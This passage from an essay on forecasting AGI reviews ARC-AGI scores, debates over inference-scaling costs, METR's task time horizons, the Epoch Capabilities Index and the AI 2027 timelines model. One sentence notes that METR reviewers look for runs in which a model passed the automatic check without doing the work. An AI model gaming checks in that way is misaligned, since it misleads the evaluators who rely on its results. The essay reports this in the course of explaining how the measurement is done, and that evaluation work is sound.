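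The disagreement matters for forecasts. Chollet took o3 as proof that progress depends on new ideas, arguing that nobody could have got these results by spending more computation on GPT-4. If he was right, the next advance might have to wait for another idea. If o3 was an ordinary language model with a new kind of training, developers could expect to get further by doing more of that training. Some evidence counts against his claim about GPT-4. ARC Prize had reported a few months earlier that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o, which scored 5% unaided. Greenblatt had it write 2,048 short programs per puzzle and tested each one against the examples. So an older model could get more than halfway to o3's lower score with enough tries and a way to check them.

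Critics also objected that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked on similar puzzles, had valued the test because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on it. She pointed to an older system that had learned to play the video game *Breakout* very well but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She argued that high scores on one kind of puzzle might be just as brittle, and that finding out would require testing variations on the puzzles and the same concepts in other settings.

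In OpenAI's defence, ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles so that people will train on them. The test puzzles were unpublished and followed different rules, so training on the published ones let o3 practise the format without seeing the answers. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

How much o3's result should have changed a forecast therefore depended on what the forecaster already believed. The result was strong evidence against the view that language models could not handle unfamiliar problems at all, but much weaker evidence about how much progress AGI still required. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that the puzzles were close to the simplest possible test of adapting to novelty, and that passing showed only that a system had some of this ability.

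Chollet had also said in advance that he would consider AGI to have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A high score on one test can't show that a system meets this standard, but a new set of puzzles can show that it doesn't, and Chollet was already preparing one.

### The harder test and its short life

Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the new test, ARC-AGI-2, even at the high setting, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. The new puzzles look like the old ones, but the designers removed the kinds that brute force had solved and made several rules interact. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into its matching hole.

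When the test came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) estimated that the December version of o3 would score about 4% at the low setting and perhaps 15% to 20% at the high setting. Most AI systems had failed on each puzzle, but at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The average test-taker scored 60%. So as far as anyone could check, Chollet's forecast for o3 was right and, if anything, too generous.

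The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had announced in December, which customers still could not buy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released model could take in images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computation available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web. It scored 41% on the old test at its low setting and 53% at medium, and at its high setting it often returned no answer. The drop from 75.7% can't settle the argument about practice puzzles, because so much else had changed.

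In June 2025, ARC Prize reported "complete failure" on ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning models from every major lab and concluded "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas. The test was nearly solved a year later. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its earlier posts, except for the GPT-5.2 figure on the second test, which is OpenAI's own, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded it:

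| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, tested version | 75.7% to 87.5% | about 4% to 20% (estimate) |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 53% | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 52.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The first test took five years to approach saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high to be distinguished. The second took less than two. A third, made up of unfamiliar games, lasted only until September 2026. Models failed the second test in June 2025 but solved it soon afterward, so their failure was weak evidence that AGI needed new ideas, unless the companies had found some and kept them secret. That December, ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needed new ideas. But it thought that reaching the accuracy its grand prize required on these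 two tests was mainly an engineering problem, while solving the puzzles efficiently enough still depended on new science.

The same post gives a reason to discount the later scores. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its chain of thought. ARC puzzles use those colours for those digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize believed that this training was raising scores on both tests, though it couldn't say by how much or whether the companies had intended it.

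This is a milder problem than leaked answers, because a model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles still has to find the rule in a new one. But the test was meant to measure how well a system copes without preparation, and by late 2025 the scores partly reflected preparation. The later scores are higher than o3's, but they are weaker evidence of how well a system handles novelty.

### Were the gains a one-off?

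o3's price raised the question of how much of the progress of reasoning models could be repeated. In 80,000 Hours' account of the argument, developers could afford to go from almost no thinking time to about a minute, but there were not enough chips in the world to go on to ten or a hundred minutes for everyday questions. Progress would then slow down once the first big increase was over.

Toby Ord made the most careful case for this view in two essays published in October 2025. In the first, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he tried to separate two effects that reinforcement learning might have had: making a model better at a given length of answer, and allowing it to make good use of a longer one. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model he took to be its base.

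He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points. He then found the score on that line at the length of the base model's shorter answers. The difference between that score and the base model's own score is the gain from training alone. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
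|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's, so each one cost about 30 times as much.

These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord had to assume that the older one was the base model. The split is also partly an accounting choice, because the base model could not have used 30 times as many tokens to the same effect. The gain in the third column therefore needed the training as well as the tokens. Ord accepted this, and wrote that enabling longer chains of thought might be the most important legacy of reinforcement learning. His argument was about cost, and the distinction still holds for that purpose.

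A company might still avoid paying for longer thinking by doing more training. In the second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argued that this would be very expensive too. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Each showed the model's AIME score rising as OpenAI increased one kind of computation about 100-fold. The score went from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, a slope about half as steep. Because both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, half the slope means that the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. To go from 20% to 80% through training alone, OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much training.

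OpenAI's graph for o3 fitted this estimate, showing that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning had raised the score from about 26% to 88%. A plausible reason for this inefficiency is that a model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it gets only one verdict on an answer that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

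Companies had been able to afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, it might have added 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3, so a tenfold increase raised the total cost by only about a tenth. Further increases would cost far more. In July 2025, xAI suggested that it had used as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total computation from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much, and each later one multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

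### Falling prices and thin data

The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Epoch agrees that reasoning models improve largely by giving longer answers, but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. Ord had looked at the newest models at their launch prices. Epoch estimates that after launch, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It falls because developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely and buy better chips.

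One of its examples is FrontierMath, where a small OpenAI reasoning model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch cautioned that small models that imitate large ones seem to be more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the fall in price may look steeper on tests than in real use.

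Epoch also thought that the 10,000-fold estimate rested on too little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as the method DeepSeek had used, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. Even if the estimate is accurate for o1 and o3, it may not hold for later models.

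Other researchers objected to Ord's framing. They argued that comparing how much computation reinforcement learning and inference each need to raise a score assumes that either could raise it, whereas no amount of inference compute would have let older models complete the longer software tasks that defeated them. According to 80,000 Hours, several AI researchers said that the main contribution of reinforcement learning was to make such tasks possible. Epoch agreed, but added that harder tasks also take more steps, so the user still pays for more tokens.

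In April 2025 the released o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.52 a puzzle. By December Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. Some of that improvement probably came from familiarity with the format, and some from cheaper tokens, which allowed more thinking for the same money. Even so, the scores are rough evidence against the idea that the gains of 2024 came from a single increase in spending that companies couldn't repeat.

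The price of matching o3's score fell much faster than Epoch's general trend. Willison records that in December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle. This was about 390 times cheaper than o3's high setting a year earlier, for a slightly better score. But the comparison exaggerates the trend because o3's high-setting run was exceptionally wasteful. Its low setting had scored 75.7% for $26 a puzzle, so most of the 390-fold fall was in the price of the last 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

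### Are AI workers getting more expensive?

Puzzles that are easy for people are an unfair test of whether AI is affordable, because people solve them so cheaply. The cost of AI on work that takes a person hours matters more for forecasts of AGI. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined that cost in December 2025, using a graph from the evaluator METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The graph showed how each model's time horizon grew as METR allowed it to spend more.

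Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly rate. For o3 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, the rate was $350, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continued, AI would be able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them. Ord called the evidence moderate. He warned that METR had based some of its OpenAI price estimates on o1, an expensive model, and that the true figures might be several times lower.

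Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cost increases that come from using more compute on the same task from those that come from doing larger tasks. If one model does a one-hour job for $3 and its successor does a ten-hour job for $30, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of paying a human to do it. AI becomes less affordable only if its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

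In a 2026 study, Redwood divided the cost of each model's tokens by METR's estimate of what a person would have cost, using tasks that the model had completed and that were about as long as its time horizon. The ratio was typically about 3% for current models, and it had not increased as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even when Redwood counted a task as done only if the AI cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons doubled about every three months.

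According to the study, Ord's hourly rates were so much higher because he divided the budget needed to reach a time horizon by the time horizon itself. That budget had to cover expensive tasks much longer than the time horizon, because a model's success at those tasks partly determines its horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The study found that this inflated the hourly rates by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

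Its own figures have weaknesses. It estimated costs from token counts and list prices, and it based them on successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper. Including failed attempts raised the cost, particularly for o1 and o3, but did not produce an upward trend. The tasks were mainly in software, where a program can often check whether an attempt has worked. In other jobs, a person may have to check the result, and the 3% figure excludes that person's time.

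Ord's critics have the stronger case on affordability. His first essay still explains well where the early gains came from, and the o3 announcement fits it well, since the most quoted score depended on 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. But the slowdown his argument pointed to did not happen. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 53% to 96% in the eleven months after December 2025, and the cost of AI on longer tasks stayed a small fraction of the cost of a person.

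Ord's estimate of how poorly reinforcement learning scales may still be correct for the methods of 2024. Companies don't publish the figures that would settle it, and they have changed their methods since. 80,000 Hours thought the gains of early 2026 probably came from many small improvements in training data, in the efficiency of reinforcement learning and in deciding which questions need long thought. Ord's calculation held these factors fixed, so it was a reasonable way to estimate the effect of more computation but unreliable for forecasting progress.

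Cost can still delay the ordinary use of an ability after it is first demonstrated. If an AI system initially cost 100 times the human wage to do a job, and its price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would match the wage in two to three years.

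## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Ord and Redwood used METR's time horizons to argue about cost, but the horizons are better known as a trend line. Because benchmarks saturate quickly, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, chose to measure tasks by how long they take humans, so that it could compare old and new models on the same scale. The resulting graph is one of the most widely shared pieces of evidence that AGI is near. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures group has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

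### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from one second to about 30 hours. Picking the shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. Software scores every attempt.

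METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as a one-hour task. The models get the same instructions, along with tools for writing and running code. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the check without doing the work.

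METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR finds the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. On this curve, a model with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, a 35% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for a five-hour task.

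A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even at the task length where a model is expected to succeed half the time, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

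### From one hour to 27

The 2025 paper covered 13 models released since 2019. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the newer models. The table shows some of those estimates, with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6:

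| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

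Growth also looked faster on the new set. METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old set, and 89 days since 2024, compared with 109. So revising the tasks, along with some differences in which models METR included, shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the old seven-month trend had continued from one hour in March 2025, the figure would have been about seven hours. The 27-hour figure is not directly comparable with those in the table because the tasks are different.

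Forecasts of this trend have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR was then using. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result came out a month later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure is much closer to her first forecast. The new tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind, but the episode is a reason not to revise a forecast heavily after one noisy measurement.

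### Extending the line

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any target is easy to calculate:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Counting from November 2026:

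| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22.4 months (autumn 2028) | 43.5 months (mid-2030) |

Kwa and colleagues had expected the one-month mark between late 2028 and early 2031.

The projected dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the present horizon. If the true horizon were half of METR's figure, each date would come one doubling time later, but if the horizon doubled half as fast, the whole wait would double. No theory requires the doubling time to stay the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the results. When METR compared different curves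 in 2025, an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. Ord had described this limit, but by November 2026 METR's measurements showed no clear sign of it.

The trend could also speed up, because very long tasks may not be much harder than fairly long ones. Cotra notes that several people can divide a month-long project and will often finish it sooner, which they can't do when debugging one failing test. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one copy might manage a much larger project and hand out pieces of it to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. METR already doesn't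 count divisible work as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. There may be few true 2,000-hour tasks to test a model on, so the lower row of the table is hard to interpret.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same two targets and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, "not a forecast of product replacement". Its error bands come from resampling the models, so they leave out uncertainty about the tasks, which are the subject of most objections to METR's graph.

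### What the objections do to the dates

If one of these objections shows that the relevant horizon is shorter by a fixed factor, then under the formula each date comes a fixed number of months later. An objection that shows slower growth is more serious, because the delay gets longer as the target gets more distant.

**Software tasks with clean checks.** METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen and mouse. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If AI's horizon in some job is 100 times shorter than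 in software, or about 16 minutes, it is 6.6 doublings behind. AI would then reach any given horizon in that job about two years later than in software at the current pace, or almost four years later if horizons double every seven months.

That estimate assumes that AI improves as fast at the other job as it does at software, and there is less evidence for this. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones but improved at a similar rate on both. But even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score. In November 2026 METR added some work that depends on judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

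Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, but grew at about the same rate. That gap is 2.3 doublings, or eight months of growth at the current pace. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

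People fail at these tasks too, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the largest group of tasks in the 2025 paper. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate is therefore too harsh on AI at long tasks, and that comparing AI with people's own success rate would be fairer. METR gives the human failures little weight because it gave its testers little incentive to finish long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by only 28% to 47%, about half a doubling.

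When METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take an insider 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR replies that the models are newcomers too, and that the contractors' times were consistent with how well AI did on those problems. This makes the measurement fair, but a company deciding whether to replace its own programmers should compare AI with insiders. At the current pace, that comparison makes the dates 8 to 15 months later.

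The last two adjustments can be combined by setting the target as a month of an insider's work, done with 80% reliability. If the factors simply multiply, the relevant horizon is 25 to 90 times shorter than the published one. The date then moves from September 2027 to some time in 2029 if horizons double every 3.6 months, and to 2031 or 2032 if they double every seven months. Both objections are sound, but together they delay the forecast by only a few years.

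By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, at least once each. Because the model failed so few tasks, METR could place its horizon only between 5.3 and 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In May it labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

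The new tasks from November 2026 deal with part of this problem, but such tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million. At the current pace, models' time horizon would double before one person could finish a 2,000-hour task.

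ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Individual time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the graph shows.

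Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in the data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. When they dropped this assumption, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came from crossing this range, so trends that start in 2023 are probably too steep. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption held fairly well, and the two statisticians do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

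### Whether AI made developers faster

METR has also measured how AI affects programmers' work, with much less dramatic results. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

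The best models at the time had horizons of about an hour, and many of the tasks took the developers a couple of hours or less. The trial tested something different from the time horizons, so it does not contradict them. The developers were insiders, an advantage METR's contractors lacked. They also had to meet their projects' standards for style and documentation, and they spent time reading and correcting what the AI wrote. The most worrying finding for forecasters is that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points. Reports from staff that AI has made them several times faster warrant caution for the same reason.

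METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore likely missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

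The slowdown measured in the early 2025 trial no longer describes current AI, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Between the two trials, the longest time horizon grew about fivefold, while measured working speed changed far less. Even allowing for the missing tasks, a longer time horizon does not translate directly into more work done.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend line, the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Suppose models A and B both take an easy test, and models B and C both take a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared on the same scale even though they took different tests.

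*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this for all the models and benchmarks at once. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score follows a logistic curve much like METR's. It is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and higher when capability is greater. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results.

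One score per model makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 between pairs from different subjects. But the score's units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so nobody can convert a gain of ten points into hours of human work.

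The index has risen faster in the era of reasoning models. Epoch reported in December 2025 that the leading score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year since. The speedup began a few months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models may not fully explain it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that showed a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

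The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress on the company's internal version of the index was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before.

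*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay, raises the more basic objection that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If so, a bend in the line might come from the scale rather than from a change in AI. METR's hours are easier to understand than Epoch's points, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that the hours have a version of the same problem.

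Both lines also draw heavily on programming, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would give. The index handles tasks badly when they are trivial for people but hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are like this, which makes it doubtful that a single scale can rank both people and AI. An AI could keep climbing the index while still failing some of those tasks, but AGI as defined here would need to do nearly all of them.

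## The AI 2027 scenario and the swings in expected dates, 2025 to 2026

METR's time horizons were a main input to *AI 2027*, the best-known attempt to date the arrival of AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a story in which a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Over the next twenty months, their expected dates for AGI moved several years later, then most of the way back. Many other people's dates moved similarly, and only some of these changes were responses to news about AI.

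### How the authors reached 2027

The scenario depends on a milestone called the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power. The system carries out experiments but doesn't have to choose them. In the scenario, it speeds up research so much that AI also takes over choosing experiments within months.

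The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80% reliability and doubles it every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, though his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. At a steady pace, those doublings would take 73 months, until spring 2031.

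Two assumptions brought that date forward. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the wait is much shorter:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months

He also assumed that AI would speed up AI research well before it could replace the programmers. With this speedup and some smaller adjustments included, his median inputs gave September 2028 for steady doubling and January 2027 for accelerating doubling, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The assumed help from AI moved one date more than two years earlier and the other more than one year earlier, so the forecast depended less on METR's graph than a reader might think.

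The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, which the authors expected AI to master in about 2026. It then adds time for whatever the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases and 6 for working without outside feedback, among other gaps. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18 months for the lack of feedback. Their paper, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, adds that even a well-defined project involves deciding where to start, which agent does which part and how to put the pieces together.

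| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | none given |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland set his final date later than either of his methods gave because he suspected, correctly, that the methods had faults he hadn't found.

*AI 2027* follows its authors' most likely year rather than their later medians. In AXRP's episode 50 (2026), Lifland said they chose the broad outline that seemed most likely, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. One example was the exact goals the AIs develop, which he thought they had given a 10% or 20% chance. A story written this way is unlikely to come true exactly as written, so it is fairer to judge it by its pace.

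### What the critics found

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The main dispute was over the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whether it starts at one second or 15 minutes. Anyone who adopts this curve has more or less settled on an early date before looking at how capable current models are.

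The AI 2027 team replied that an accelerating curve has to be right eventually. METR measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The team now thinks it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. The argument shows that the trend must accelerate at some point if AI is to surpass people at everything, but not that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

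They accepted other criticisms. Their program estimated how much AI would speed up research at points between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up grows from 1.1 times to 8.5 times and should be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but a bug made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. After further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median on the trend method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid each critic $500.

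They rejected titotal's broader complaint that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. They argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, and that a rough model is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of modelling, but people can't learn much about a particular year from a median that moves by more than two years when outsiders check the work.

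### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced both methods in December 2025. Its new forecasting model has three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An automated coder could replace a company's entire programming staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher would make the human researchers unnecessary too.
- A top-expert-dominating AI would at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat higher bar than AGI as defined here.

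The model still uses METR's trend, but ties it to computing power and better algorithms instead of the calendar. The time horizon grows more slowly if growth in the chip supply slows, and faster if AI helps with research. Once AI can do all the coding, the pace of progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Even a company with unlimited programmers would have to wait for its computers to run the experiments.

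With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. The group broke down the difference:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
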